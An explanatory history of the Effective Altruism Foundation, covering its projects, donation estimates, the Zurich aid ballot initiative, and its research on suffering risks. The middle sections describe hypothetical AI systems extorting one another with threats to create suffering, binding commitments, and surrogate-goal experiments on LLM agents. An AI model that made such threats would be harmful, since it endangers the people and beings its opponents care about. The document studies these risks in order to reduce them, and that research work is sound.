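# The Effective Altruism Foundation, 2013 to 2020: its track record and its influence on AI safety priorities

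## What the foundation was and what it tried to do

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF; in German, Stiftung für Effektiven Altruismus) was a group of charities in Switzerland and Germany. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Between 2013 and 2020, EAF and its forerunners raised money for other charities, campaigned for animals, launched a ballot initiative on Zurich's aid budget, supported local groups and did research. Research gradually displaced the other work, and by the end of 2019 EAF's single stated mission was to reduce the risk of suffering on an enormous scale. It focused mostly on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). EAF dropped its name in March 2020.

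### The ideas

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. An s-risk (the s stands for suffering) is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all suffering on Earth so far. If an engineered virus killed every human being, almost everyone would consider it a catastrophe, but human suffering would end with the last death. Suppose instead that humanity survives and its machines spread to other star systems, where they run trillions of computer programs that can feel pain, because nobody checked whether they could. This would be an s-risk because there would be more suffering than Earth has ever seen, even though the humans may be living very well.

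The second story is close to what EAF had in mind. When a reader of EAF's plans for 2020 asked whether its s-risks mostly involved artificial minds, the answer was yes, with some allowance for dangers nobody has thought of yet. S-risks and existential risks overlap, since a civilisation stuck in such a state has also lost most of its potential. Max Daniel, who introduced s-risks to a wide effective altruist audience in a 2017 talk, called them the worst existential risks in the talk's title.

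Two further ideas, longtermism and suffering-focused ethics, explain why anyone would build an organisation around this. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Suffering-focused ethics covers moral views that give special priority to preventing suffering. According to its *About us* page, EAF's successor, the Center on Long-Term Risk, is pluralist about values and holds a moderate version, that large amounts of happiness cannot easily outweigh extreme suffering. Someone who accepts both ideas will probably care about s-risks. EAF asked its donors to care about the long-term future and to accept at least one of three things: some form of suffering-focused ethics, that s-risks are not unlikely compared with very good futures, or that work on s-risks is neglected and reasonably tractable. Donors therefore did not have to accept suffering-focused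 ethics. They also had to trust EAF's strategy, which meant, for instance, giving at least a 5–10% chance to transformative AI within 20 years.

### From Basel to London

Holly Morgan, a former director of the charity The Life You Can Save, described the early Swiss scene in *Effective Altruism Camp in Switzerland*, her account for the charity of a weekend at a ski resort in about 2013. Around 30 people came. The Swiss activists had founded several small organisations and had briefly got meat banned from their university cafeteria, which led to 150 newspaper articles. Morgan noticed more interest in animals there than among effective altruists in English-speaking countries.

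Two of those organisations, GBS Switzerland and Effective Altruism Switzerland, became EAF. GBS Switzerland was the Basel chapter of a German humanist foundation, the Giordano Bruno Stiftung, and Effective Altruism Switzerland was an association meant to connect the rest. According to EAF's transparency page, GBS Switzerland transferred all its activities and funds to EAF in November 2015, and Effective Altruism Switzerland dissolved a month later. Strictly speaking, most of the record before the end of 2015 therefore belongs to these predecessors. The new foundation's charter covered poverty, animal suffering, international cooperation and future technologies, with the aim of improving the lives of as many sentient beings as possible.

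The foundation's research arm, the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), is older than the foundation. In July 2013 Brian Tomasik, a Microsoft employee who had been publishing essays on reducing suffering since 2006, ran a Facebook poll to name the new organisation, which would research future suffering, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*. Volunteers did all of FRI's work in 2013, and its expenses in 2014 were $28,422, as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page shows.

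EAF's accounts show roughly how fast that changed. Excluding the money that EAF's predecessors passed on to other charities, research accounted for about 10% of the total in 2014, and FRI for about 18% in 2015. In 2016 the board gave FRI half of all unrestricted donations, CHF 438,622 out of CHF 877,918. The categories differ slightly from year to year, but research was clearly becoming the priority before EAF described itself as a research organisation.

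In 2016, EAF doubled from about 12.5 to 25 full-time posts and changed its executive management. Its *Annual Review 2017* concluded that EAF had expanded too fast without adequate long-term planning. By the end of 2017, it was down to 18.5 posts, with half of the reduction due to spinning off its animal politics project.

EAF was working from Berlin by the time of its plans for 2018, which still described three roughly equal lines of work: community building, fundraising, and research on s-risks. A year later, in *Our plans for 2019*, executive directors Stefan Torges and Jonas Vollmer named the worst s-risks from advanced AI as the current focus and announced that EAF would hand over most of its community building. In a review of its 2018 fundraising, EAF explained that it thought research on worst-case AI outcomes was comparatively neglected, that it believed it had a comparative advantage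 in this research, and that money had become less of a bottleneck for effective altruism as a whole.

EAF changed how it worked as well as what it worked on. By its own account, people worried about s-risks and people worried about extinction worked together very little until 2018, despite their shared interest in AI, and EAF's work received less attention as a result. After asking other longtermists for feedback, it cut back public moral advocacy and put more into research. In 2019 it moved its headquarters to Primrose Hill in London to be nearer the researchers there and in Oxford, and to make hiring and keeping staff easier.

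On 6 March 2020, FRI became the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), and EAF kept its own name only for its legal entities. The announcement, Effective Altruism Foundation's *EAF/FRI are now the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)* (2020), explains the change. "Foundational Research Institute" sounded grandiose for a small group, and British law protects the word "institute". "Effective Altruism Foundation" no longer described the work, and people confused it with the Centre for Effective Altruism, a separate British charity. Staff and community members considered more than 600 ideas for a name. They kept the word "suffering" out of it because academics tended to associate the word with direct charity or activism.

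EAF no longer operates. CLR's operations moved to an independent British charity at the end of 2021. The Swiss foundation has been in liquidation since 16 December 2024, according to EAF's legal notice, and CLR dates the end of EAF's operations to 2025. CLR is still active. The Charity Commission's *Center on Long-Term Risk* entry lists its 2024 income as £2.31 million, well over twice EAF's budget for 2020.

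### The projects and what became of them

- **Foundational Research Institute.** Research on how to reduce suffering in the long-term future. It became CLR and outlived its parent.
- **Raising for Effective Giving (REG).** Fundraising among professional poker players. Four people from that world, Liv Boeree, Igor Kurganov, Philipp Gruissem and Stefan Huber, founded it in 2014, according to the EA Forum's *Raising for Effective Giving* entry. Attempts to copy the model in e-sports, fantasy sports and finance failed, and at the end of 2019 EAF planned to maintain REG without expanding it.
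- **Sentience Politics.** A political organisation for animals, launched in 2013. It became independent in 2017 and went on to run ballot initiatives of its own.
- **Wild-Animal Suffering Research.** A project in ecology, biology and economics that split off from Sentience Politics in June 2017. In January 2019 it merged with another group, Utility Farm, to form the Wild Animal Initiative, which is independent of EAF.
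- **Tax-deductible regranting.** A service that let German, Swiss and Dutch donors deduct gifts to charities abroad. At the end of 2019 EAF was looking for a successor to take it over.
- **German-speaking community building.** Support for 32 local groups, along with conferences and career advice. EAF handed this to the Centre for Effective Altruism and local groups from 2018, and later admitted that it could have done more to smooth the transition in Germany.

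Two of the six projects left EAF and became independent or part of something independent, and another became the whole organisation. This makes EAF's record harder to judge. Lucius Caviola, a co-founder, describes EAF as a project incubator, and an incubator can fairly claim some credit for what its projects do after they leave. How much credit is a matter of judgement, because later staff and donors did that work.

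### Money, and the difference it made

EAF was small, with a 2018 budget of CHF 953,679 for 14 to 19 full-time posts. It budgeted $925,000 for 12 posts in 2019 and $994,000 for 7.4 posts in 2020. The franc and the dollar were close to par, so the budget hardly changed while the staff fell by about half. EAF attributed the higher cost per person in 2020 to London prices and the loss of free office space in Berlin. Its income was also fragile. Torges and Vollmer acknowledged that a very small number of donors supplied 80% of it in 2018.

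The sums EAF moved to other charities were much larger. For 2018, it reported raising $5.16 million from poker players, about 34% of it for longtermist charities, and regranting $2.49 million. These two figures are not directly comparable, because only the first excludes money that the donors would have given anyway.

The difference between them is counterfactual impact, meaning what happened compared with what would have happened without the organisation. If someone in Berlin gives $100 to an American charity through EAF, and would have given $100 directly if EAF had not existed, the donor saves some tax but the charity receives no more than it would have anyway. EAF tried to estimate the real gain for both projects, then subtracted its expenses and the value of its staff's time.

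| 2018 | Poker fundraising | Regranting |
|---|---|---|
| Donations registered | about $7.47 million | $2,494,210 |
| Would not have happened otherwise | about $5.16 million | $385,609 |
| Expenses | $68,505 | $102,758 |
| Opportunity cost of staff | $150,000 | $225,000 |
| Estimated net impact | about $4.94 million | $57,851 |

The service handled nearly $2.5 million, but EAF's best guess was that it achieved about as much as a single gift of $58,000. That estimate subtracts a large opportunity cost, because EAF assumed that each full-time employee could otherwise have taken a very well-paid job and donated $250,000 a year. Without that assumption, the net figure is about $283,000.

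The estimate of extra donations is shakier still. EAF reasoned that losing the tax deduction makes giving more expensive, and that people respond by giving less. It assumed a price elasticity of −1, which means roughly that a 1% rise in price cuts donations by 1%, and arrived at

C = A × √(1 − t)

where A is the amount that donors actually gave, C is what they would have given without the deduction, and t is their marginal tax rate. For Germany EAF took t as 33%. A donor who gave $100 would then have given about $82 without EAF, and EAF credits itself with the other $18.

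The problem with this formula is that it uses the donor's total outlay as the "price", whereas economists normally use the cost of giving one dollar. For this donor, that is 67 cents with the deduction and a full dollar without it. With that price, the same elasticity implies that the donor would have given $67 without the deduction, and EAF's share rises from $18 to $33. Across the three countries, the correction would raise the extra donations to around $700,000 and the net impact to between $360,000 and $410,000. EAF said that it was not very confident in the method and invited corrections. It also thought the figure was probably too low because some donors would have switched to less effective charities at home. The $57,851 is best read as a rough indication that the gain was a small part of the money handled.

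The poker figure also rests on judgement, but of a different kind. Well over half of it came from one matching campaign in December 2018, the Double Up Drive. EAF credited itself with all $2.72 million of the matching money because the matchers had learned about effective altruism through REG. For other gifts of $10,000 or more, it looked at the donor's history and asked the donor and the charity what would have happened otherwise. Where it knew nothing, it credited the campaign with only 10% of the gift. This method is more careful than those in most charity fundraising reports, but it assumes that the poker players would never have come across effective altruism by another route. EAF conceded that some of them probably would have, but considered the error minor because REG was so dominant in poker philanthropy.

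### What different evidence can establish

The difference EAF made is easier to measure for donations, which can be counted in dollars, than for its other work, where the strength of the evidence varies. A published paper shows that EAF produced something. If outsiders cite it or build on it, they found it useful, though they might have reached the same idea a year later without it. Votes and budgets are recorded officially rather than by EAF, and someone had to launch the initiative, so the link between EAF's work and the result is more direct. Policy papers are weaker evidence because an official can read one and change nothing. Careers and grants show where people and money went, but people who join a small organisation devoted to s-risks often cared about s-risks already. Outside reviewers are independent but still have to rely on what the organisation tells them.

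Most of the figures for EAF come from EAF itself. Auditors examined its accounts for several years, which checked what it spent but not what would have happened without it. EAF also published its mistakes. Its plans for 2020 alone list too little written research, a clumsy handover in Germany and two failed attempts at hiring. This is a reason to think it reported in good faith, but the impact estimates were still made by the people whose impact they measure.

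## Published research on s-risks and AI conflict

In its early research, FRI mostly argued that s-risks deserved attention. From about 2017, its researchers focused more on conflict between advanced AI systems, one possible cause of s-risks, and on making such conflict less harmful. This later work is more technical, and researchers were still extending it in 2026.

### Where the concept came from

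The idea of s-risks is older than EAF and FRI. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) described several ways a spacefaring civilisation could multiply suffering. Settlers might take wild animals to other planets, where most would die painfully soon after birth, as they do on Earth. Scientists might simulate vast numbers of minds, and AI systems might depend on subprograms that work enough like pain to count as suffering. Tomasik estimated a probability of about 70% that colonising space would cause more suffering than it prevents, not counting happiness. He still advised against trying to stop it. He thought the people who develop the technology would probably end up with most of the power, so those who care most about suffering would achieve more by cooperating with them in return for safeguards.

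The 70% is a personal guess, and one of Tomasik's own calculations shows how easily the answer could change. Suppose an expansion guided by human values causes 0.5 units of suffering, and one guided by aliens or a rogue AI causes 1 unit. If humans have an even chance of keeping control of their expansion, it causes 0.75 units in expectation. Humans going first then reduces expected suffering only if there is more than a 75% chance that aliens would otherwise take the same region.

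David Althaus and Lukas Gloor of FRI defined this worry as a category of risk, s-risks, in *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), and credited Tomasik with essentially coining the term. They added a clear distinction between s-risks and existential risk, which covers both extinction and futures full of suffering. They imagined a future with 10³⁵ happy individuals and 10²⁵ unhappy ones. The unhappy ones make this an s-risk, but it need not be an existential risk, because humanity may still have achieved most of its potential.

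Althaus and Gloor compared preventing extinction to buying tickets in a lottery whose outcomes are possible futures. Whether the tickets are worth buying depends partly on how much happiness a person thinks it takes to outweigh a given amount of suffering. Someone who thinks it takes 100 units of happiness to outweigh one unit of suffering should want the tickets only if they expect the future's ratio of happiness to suffering to exceed 100 to 1. Some prominent effective altruists had privately estimated that ratio at a million to one, which Althaus and Gloor thought was far too high.

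Althaus and Gloor also argued that many unlikely scenarios can add up to a fairly likely one. For example, if ten independent scenarios each have a 2% chance, the chance that at least one happens is about 18%. The arithmetic is correct, but people who doubt s-risks will dispute the 2%, and Althaus and Gloor did not estimate the individual probabilities. They conceded in a footnote that the same processes could create happy minds by accident.

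Daniel's talk *S-risks* (2017) gave newcomers a simpler account, sorting risks by how many individuals they affect and how bad the outcome is for each. A fatal car crash is terrible for a few people. The life of a chicken in a battery cage may be worse than no life at all, and an s-risk combines that severity with a cosmic scale. Daniel presented s-risks as a kind of existential risk, which does not fit Althaus and Gloor's example, but a note added in 2019 says that some s-risks may not be existential risks.

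Daniel rejected the argument that people should work on s-risks simply because they are the worst risks, since probability, tractability and neglect matter too. He argued that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction from AI, because they require only artificial sentience and superintelligent AI, both of which people worried about AI already discuss. This makes s-risks hard to dismiss as fantasy, but the comparison is weaker than it seems, because most s-risk scenarios also require something to create machines that can suffer in enormous numbers, and extinction does not.

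Sotala and Gloor (2017) made a similar claim in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, published in the journal *Informatica*. This gave academics a journal article to cite instead of a web essay or a talk. The paper argued that s-risks are comparable to extinction risks in severity and probability, that many value systems have a common interest in preventing them, and that superintelligent AI could cause them or help prevent them.

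People outside FRI also thought about such outcomes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had written about "mindcrime", the mistreatment of sentient programs inside an AI, and had used the phrase "hyper-existential catastrophe". People would probably still have discussed futures worse than extinction without FRI, but FRI gave these futures a common name and a definition.

### Why capable agents might still fight

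By 2019, EAF divided s-risks into those caused by malevolence, accidents and conflict. It considered conflict among the most important, tractable and neglected of these. It particularly feared threats against altruistic values. An AI that does not care about suffering could threaten to create it because its opponent does care. Althaus and Gloor had mentioned this kind of extortion only briefly in 2016.

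Jesse Clifton, a doctoral student in statistics whom EAF hired part-time in 2019, was the main author of the agenda that followed, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. It draws on game theory, international relations and machine learning, among other fields. It starts from a puzzle about conflict in general. Suppose two AI systems compete for resources worth 100, and a war would destroy 40 and leave each side with 30 on average. Any split that gives each side more than 30 is better for both than war, so intelligent agents ought to find one.

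Two AIs may fail to reach a deal for several reasons. One may think the other is bluffing when it is serious, or they may have different ideas of a fair split. An agent can also gain by committing itself in advance. Once a victim has refused to give in, carrying out the threat usually leaves the threatener worse off, so a threat works only if the victim believes the threatener will carry it out anyway. An AI might be able to prove that it will by handing the decision to a program with fixed instructions. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda on bargaining, two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can check what the other has done. The demands add up to 120%, and neither successor can back down.

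Intelligence alone may not be enough to end conflict between AIs. A clever AI could promise to drop its demand if the other side had made an incompatible one, but CLR argues that the other side could exploit this by demanding more, so each may prefer to stay inflexible. The argument assumes that several powerful AI systems exist at once, which the agenda treats as an open question. If a single system dominates, there is less reason to worry about bargaining between AIs.

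The ability to make binding promises can also help. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both cooperated than if both defected. Moshe Tennenholtz, a computer scientist, proposed letting each player submit a program that can read the other's code. A program could then be written to cooperate only with an exact copy of itself, but two such programs won't cooperate if their code differs by even one character.

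Oesterheld's "Robust program equilibrium", published in *Theory and Decision* in 2018, offers a more robust solution. His program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, say 5%. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would act against it and copies that action. Two such programs would simulate each other, but each step has a 5% chance of ending the chain, so it stops after about 20 steps on average. Because the last program in the chain cooperates and the others copy it, both players cooperate. Against a program that always defects, this program cooperates 5% of the time.

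### Surrogate goals

Some threats will probably be made anyway, and FRI's best-known technical idea is a way to limit the harm when they are carried out. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann proposed giving an agent an extra goal that its owner has no stake in. In his example, Alice fears death threats, so she comes to care intensely about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. If the plan works, an extortionist threatens to make the sphere instead of threatening her life. Alice may still pay, but if she refuses and the threat is carried out, the result is a harmless metal sphere.

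Suppose that a target who faces a threat pays 40 with probability 0.9. The rest of the time it refuses, and the threatener carries out the threat, which costs the target 100. The expected loss is

0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 100 = 46

If the threat falls on a harmless surrogate, the target pays just as often but loses nothing when it refuses:

0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 0 = 36

The 10 saved comes entirely from cases where the threatener carries out the threat. Surrogate goals don't reduce the 36 lost to extortion.

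This only works if the threatener finds threatening the surrogate at least as worthwhile as threatening the real goal. If the target gives in nine times out of ten to protect its real goal but only half the time to protect the sphere, the threatener will go back to the real goal and the expected loss will return to 46. The target must also be no more likely to give in than before, because giving in too readily makes extortion more profitable and so attracts more of it. Finally, the threatener must not demand more. In this example, either a rise of about 28% in the number of threats or a rise in the demand from 40 to just over 51 would cancel the whole saving.

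Baumann therefore wanted surrogate goals to be neutral for the threatener, but he admitted that this is hard to arrange. A new mine could make platinum spheres cheaper to produce, and so make it cheaper to threaten Alice. The threatener must also believe that Alice really cares about spheres, and once she does, she has a reason to keep it secret. If her relatives choose different surrogate goals, a threat against hers no longer pressures the whole family as a death threat did, so the extortionist may prefer the death threat. In a 2018 follow-up, *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann added that neither side usually knows exactly how attractive each threat is to the other.

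According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work at FRI in 2016, and Baumann named the idea and published it in 2017. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky independently considered something similar but rejected it, because an agent that truly cared about the surrogate would have reason to protect it with another surrogate. Baumann thought a commitment against further changes could solve this. Since FRI was not the only source of the basic idea, its clearest contribution was to keep working on it after Yudkowsky had dismissed it.

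### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer generalised surrogate goals in "Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing", which they presented at a conference in 2021. They considered people who hand a negotiation to representatives, such as AI agents, without knowing how those representatives will play. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the representatives' instructions that leaves nobody worse off, however the negotiation would have gone under the original instructions.

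The extortion example shows what "safe" adds. Suppose that carrying out either threat costs the threatener 5.

| The target's choice | Target's result, real threat | Target's result, surrogate threat | Threatener's result, either threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays | −40 | −40 | +40 |
| Refuses | −100 | 0 | −5 |

The figures 46 and 36 depended on a 0.9 chance of paying. The table does not contain that probability. In each row, the target does at least as well with the surrogate and the threatener does equally well, so nobody has to predict how often the target will pay. In symbols, a new game G′ is a safe Pareto improvement on a game G if every outcome a that could occur in G has a matching outcome Φ(a) in G′ with

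uᵢ(Φ(a)) ≥ uᵢ(a) for every player i

and the inequality is strict for at least one player in at least one possible outcome. Here uᵢ measures what the original player cares about, so a burned surrogate counts as zero even though the representative hates it.

The matching depends on the assumption, stated formally in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), that the representatives play two games with the same structure in the same way. This is reasonable for a representative that treats the two threats alike, but less safe for a person or an AI that knows one of the threats is harmless and may therefore resist more firmly or demand more.

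Researchers at CLR tried to address this by looking at what each side would choose for itself. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) studied programs that keep their original demands but renegotiate if those demands clash. For instance, one AI demands half the influence over a successor's values, while another demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, both keep their demands, but if they fail to agree, they fight without the device. The researchers proved that, under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player prefers to use such a program.

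These assumptions are the weak point. CLR still treats it as an open question whether the results hold if one side commits first, or if neither can verify how the other would have acted in different circumstances. Meanwhile, *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies the framework to anyone choosing between two games for others to play. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) let players destroy some of their own gains or transfer them to each other, and found that this substantially outperformed earlier methods in experiments.

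Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, applied the original idea of surrogate goals to language models. In one of their examples, a rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the user's business unless the user leaves a market. The surrogate threat is to burn $100, which costs the rival the same but does not harm the user. The researchers built 101 scenarios with matching pairs of threats and checked whether an agent responded to both threats in the same way.

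Simply instructing the model to adopt the surrogate goal worked much less well than the alternatives. One was to train the model on examples in which it answered a surrogate threat as it would have answered the real one. Another used three separate prompts, in which the model checked whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, rewrote that threat as an ordinary one, and then responded to the rewritten version. The last prompt did not mention surrogate goals, so the model could not be influenced by knowing that the threat was harmless. The two methods matched the target behaviour about equally well, but the three-prompt method had fewer side effects in other situations.

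The experiment tested whether an agent can treat two threats alike when its only options are to give in or refuse. It did not test whether an extortionist would believe that the agent does so and switch to the surrogate threat. In the version that Oesterheld and colleagues used, the extortionist has no reason to prefer one threat to the other and may still choose the harmful one.

### Who used the research

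The concept of s-risks has spread beyond EAF. The Future of Life Institute, which works on existential risk, devoted a podcast episode to Sotala's work on the subject. According to the EA Forum's entry on s-risks, the careers charity 80,000 Hours rated them a "potential highest priority area" in 2022, meaning that they might prove to be a top priority if people examined them more closely. EAF had also been urging such groups to cover s-risks, so it influenced them through persuasion as well as through its papers.

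The technical work has had a narrower reach. The 2026 experiment cites both Baumann's post and Clifton's agenda, which directly links EAF's research to current AI safety work. However, Oesterheld and Clifton are two of its five authors, and a third, Maxime Riché, regularly co-authors CLR research. The 2024 paper on renegotiation had three authors, all writing for CLR, and Sauerberg had worked on surrogate goals with CLR researchers before his 2026 paper. These citations are good evidence that the research programme survived EAF, but much weaker evidence about whether it convinced people who did not already belong to it.

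The clearest sign of outside interest is that Conitzer, an established academic, co-wrote both the 2021 paper and the 2026 study. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, has discussed surrogate goals on the 80,000 Hours podcast and contributed ideas to CLR's 2026 agenda.

It is harder to credit EAF with the wider growth of research on cooperation between AI systems. When Oesterheld and colleagues introduce the risks of AI systems with conflicting goals, they cite Clifton's agenda alongside two other works from 2020, one by Allan Dafoe and colleagues and one by Andrew Critch and David Krueger. Several groups had taken up related questions at about the same time, so the field would very likely have grown without EAF. Dafoe wrote a paper with CLR researchers in 2021, on AI agents that disagree about what is fair, but that collaboration came too late to explain his 2020 work. Many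 researchers now study how groups of AI agents behave, but this is not evidence that they got the subject from FRI.

EAF's slow publishing probably limited its influence. CLR lists 140 research items from 2009 to 2026, but many are essays and blog posts. Besides the articles in *Informatica* and *Theory and Decision*, the journal papers from EAF's later years include one by Oesterheld in *Synthese* and one in *Foresight* by 14 authors, including FRI's Sotala. Oesterheld's paper examines which decision theory an AI follows if it is trained to seek an overseer's approval.

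FRI had put a list of open research questions online by 2015, but Clifton's full agenda did not appear until more than six years after FRI's founding. At the end of 2018, Torges and Vollmer admitted that EAF had not given enough priority to compiling its internal research and publishing an agenda. They thought doing so would probably have improved coordination with researchers elsewhere. In 2019, EAF circulated nine internal articles and working papers only to people who attended its workshops, so other researchers could not read or cite them. At the end of that year, EAF was satisfied with its internal drafts but acknowledged that it had fallen short of its goals for written output, even counting papers meant only for sharing with peers. It still had no lead researcher with academic experience and management skills, and hoped Clifton would take the role in mid-2020.

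## Ballot initiatives and policy papers in Switzerland and Germany

EAF's research mostly reached specialists, but its campaign for more and better foreign aid reached voters in Zurich, Switzerland's largest city, and the results appear in public budgets. Anyone in Zurich who collects enough signatures can force a binding vote on a proposal. The city council can put an alternative text, called a counterproposal, to voters, and the sponsors then often withdraw their own version.

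### The Zurich aid initiative

In May 2016, EAF began collecting signatures for an initiative that would have made Zurich spend 1% of its budget on highly effective aid charities. This would have raised the city's annual spending on development aid from about $3 million to about $87 million. The money was to go to projects that independent research, particularly randomised controlled trials, had found cost-effective. Volunteers, most of them animal rights activists, and paid collectors had six months to gather 3,000 handwritten signatures. EAF handed in the signatures at city hall that November.

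The council and influential charities thought the increase was extreme and disliked the focus on trials. EAF had given the initiative about a 9% chance of passing, but later concluded that the real chance was below 1%. It blamed internal disagreements that it had not taken the time to resolve. In 2016 a reader had already asked whether a smaller demand would do better, and EAF had replied that it would make little difference, because any increase would look large next to $3 million and "1%" was catchy. The journalist Metzler (2019) reported shortly before the vote that 87 million francs was too much even for the left-wing and green parties.

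But those parties liked the aim, so the council worked on a counterproposal. By EAF's account, the first draft did not mention effectiveness. In June 2018 Vollmer presented the initiative to the council's finance commission and promised to withdraw it in return for changes to the draft. The new text set aid at between 0.3% and 1% of the city's tax revenue, then about 5 to 18 million francs, and allowed the city to pay less after large deficits. It also required grants to be "based on the available scientific research on effectiveness and cost-effectiveness", in the translation EAF uses. The council approved it by 79 votes to 38.

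On 17 November 2019, 69.7% of voters accepted the counterproposal, with a turnout of 36%. Two parties had opposed it. The right-wing Swiss People's Party (SVP) argued that foreign aid was a federal task and mostly useless. The liberal FDP expected more bureaucracy and complained that supporters had no clear idea where the money would go.

### How much money the vote moved

EAF estimated that the initiative cost about $220,000, of which about $25,000 was cash and nearly all the rest was the value of senior staff's time. It estimated the present value of the extra development funding at $20–160 million. It assumed that the city would pay an extra $5 million a year, or $4 million after allowing for years in which deficits let it pay less. It counted this funding over about 50 years, with a discount rate between 2% and 12%.

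The formula for a constant yearly sum is

PV = A × (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ) / r

where A is the extra money per year, r is the discount rate and n is the number of years. With A at $5 million, r at 2% and n at 50, the result is about $157 million, close to the top of EAF's range. The bottom is harder to reach. Even $4 million a year at 12% comes to $33 million, so $20 million requires a smaller increase or one that lasts only about eight years.

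Actual spending figures from city records can now replace the forecast. Gemeinderat von Zürich's *Substanzielles Protokoll 121. Sitzung des Gemeinderats von Zürich* (2024), the minutes of a budget debate in the city council, puts the aid budget at 8 million francs a year from 2020. The city spent less than it budgeted: 6.7 million in 2021, 6.8 million in 2022 and 6.9 million in 2023, an average of 6.8 million a year.

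How much of this was additional depends on the baseline. EAF used a baseline of 3 million, which Metzler confirms was the usual amount in earlier years. But Metzler reported that the city would spend around 5 million on foreign aid in 2019, before the new rule applied. That figure may include emergency relief, which Zurich budgets separately, so the two baselines may not cover the same spending. With the franc and the dollar close to par, the estimates compare as follows.

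| Extra aid per year | Present value at 2% | Present value at 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million (EAF's headline increase) | 157 million | 42 million |
| 4 million (EAF, allowing for deficits) | 126 million | 33 million |
| 3.8 million (actual spending, compared with 3 million) | 119 million | 32 million |
| 1.8 million (actual spending, compared with 5 million) | 57 million | 15 million |

EAF's forecast therefore holds up well if 3 million is the right baseline, and was about twice too high if 5 million is.

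The first years give some support to the assumption that the budget decision would last fifty years. The deficit exception has hardly mattered, since the city had surpluses of 297 million francs in 2022 and 231 million in 2023, according to Stadt Zürich's *Rechnung 2023* (2024). By late 2024, tax revenue had grown so much that 8 million francs was only about 0.3% of it, barely the legal minimum. The council raised the 2025 budget to 10 million, and the Social Democrat who introduced the motion cited the 2019 vote to justify it. Better evidence of durability than EAF could have offered in 2019 came from the FDP speaker, who still thought that a city should not be doing development aid but said that his party would respect the vote and not try to abolish the spending.

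### The cost to taxpayers

An obvious objection to these figures is that Zurich's taxpayers provide the money. Someone who donates $100 to a charity does so willingly, but the minority who voted no must pay too, as must companies and foreign residents, who have no vote. EAF acknowledged that more aid meant higher taxes or cuts elsewhere in the budget, but it did not estimate this cost or include it in the $220,000.

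EAF's other assumptions suggest how large the omission is. It guessed that cash transfers to very poor people do perhaps 30 times as much good as giving the same money to random people worldwide, and that these transfers are 1 to 10 times as cost-effective as Zurich's aid. A franc of Zurich's aid would then do 3 to 30 times as much good as a franc given to a random person. Most people in Zurich are far richer than that person and would miss the franc less, so subtracting the taxpayers' loss should remove no more than a third of the benefit. This answers the objection only if a franc is weighed by how much its owner needs it, and someone who thinks a city owes more to its own residents would subtract more.

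The quality of the aid matters more to the result. EAF calculated that the initiative raised $80 to $1,100 for every dollar spent, but that this was worth only $1.40 to $50 in donations to charities recommended by GiveWell, an American charity evaluator. In 2016 EAF had forecast a ratio of about 300 to 1 on this second measure, with a pessimistic estimate of 2 to 1 and an optimistic one of 4,000 to 1. The two calculations count costs slightly differently, but the central forecast was clearly much too high.

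### Credit for a text the council wrote

EAF can reasonably claim credit for getting Zurich to vote on aid in 2019, because there would have been no counterproposal without an initiative. It can claim less credit for the result. Three-quarters of counterproposals in the city had passed, and 59% of Swiss voters, and far more on the left, wanted more foreign aid. EAF itself put the chance of this one passing at 77%. The parties also paid most of the final campaign's cost of roughly $20,000, and EAF contributed $5,000.

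City politicians did much to determine the size of the increase. The legal minimum of 0.3% was worth about 5 million francs in 2019, roughly what Metzler reported the city was already spending. Daniel Leupi, the Green politician in charge of the city's finances, announced before the vote that he would budget 8 million if the measure passed. A left-leaning council might eventually have raised aid anyway. If the 2019 increase was an early response to the initiative, EAF deserves some credit for that too, but if it had other causes, spending was already rising without EAF.

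No formula can settle how to divide the credit, but if EAF deserves only a tenth of the table's lowest figure of $15 million, that is still $1.5 million, or about $7 for each dollar of cost. To compare such figures with donations to GiveWell's charities, however, EAF divides them by between 20 and 60, which leaves well under a dollar. The initiative almost certainly raised more money than it cost, but whether it did more good than giving $220,000 directly to a top charity depends on how much credit EAF gets and how well Zurich spends the money.

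### Who gets the grants

EAF cared most about the effectiveness clause, which it said it had negotiated. It believed the clause was the first effectiveness requirement in Swiss legislation on development cooperation. The German wording is softer than the translation. In the German, grant-making "orientiert sich an" the research, which is closer to "takes its bearings from" than to "is based on". The German text also lists transparency and ecology alongside effectiveness.

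*Module B*, the City of Zurich's guide for charities seeking project grants, sets out the rules that the city adopted. Applicants need a Swiss headquarters and certification from ZEWO, which accredits Swiss charities. The city pays at most half of a project's costs, up to 125,000 francs for one year. Each application or report must include a results framework, which states what the project should achieve and how the charity will measure it. The city offers charity staff a free two-day course on these frameworks with the university ETH Zurich. An expert commission advises the mayor on the grants. It recommended 50 applications worth 3.64 million francs in 2021 and 41 worth 3.73 million in 2022. These project grants made up a little over half of the aid spending in each year.

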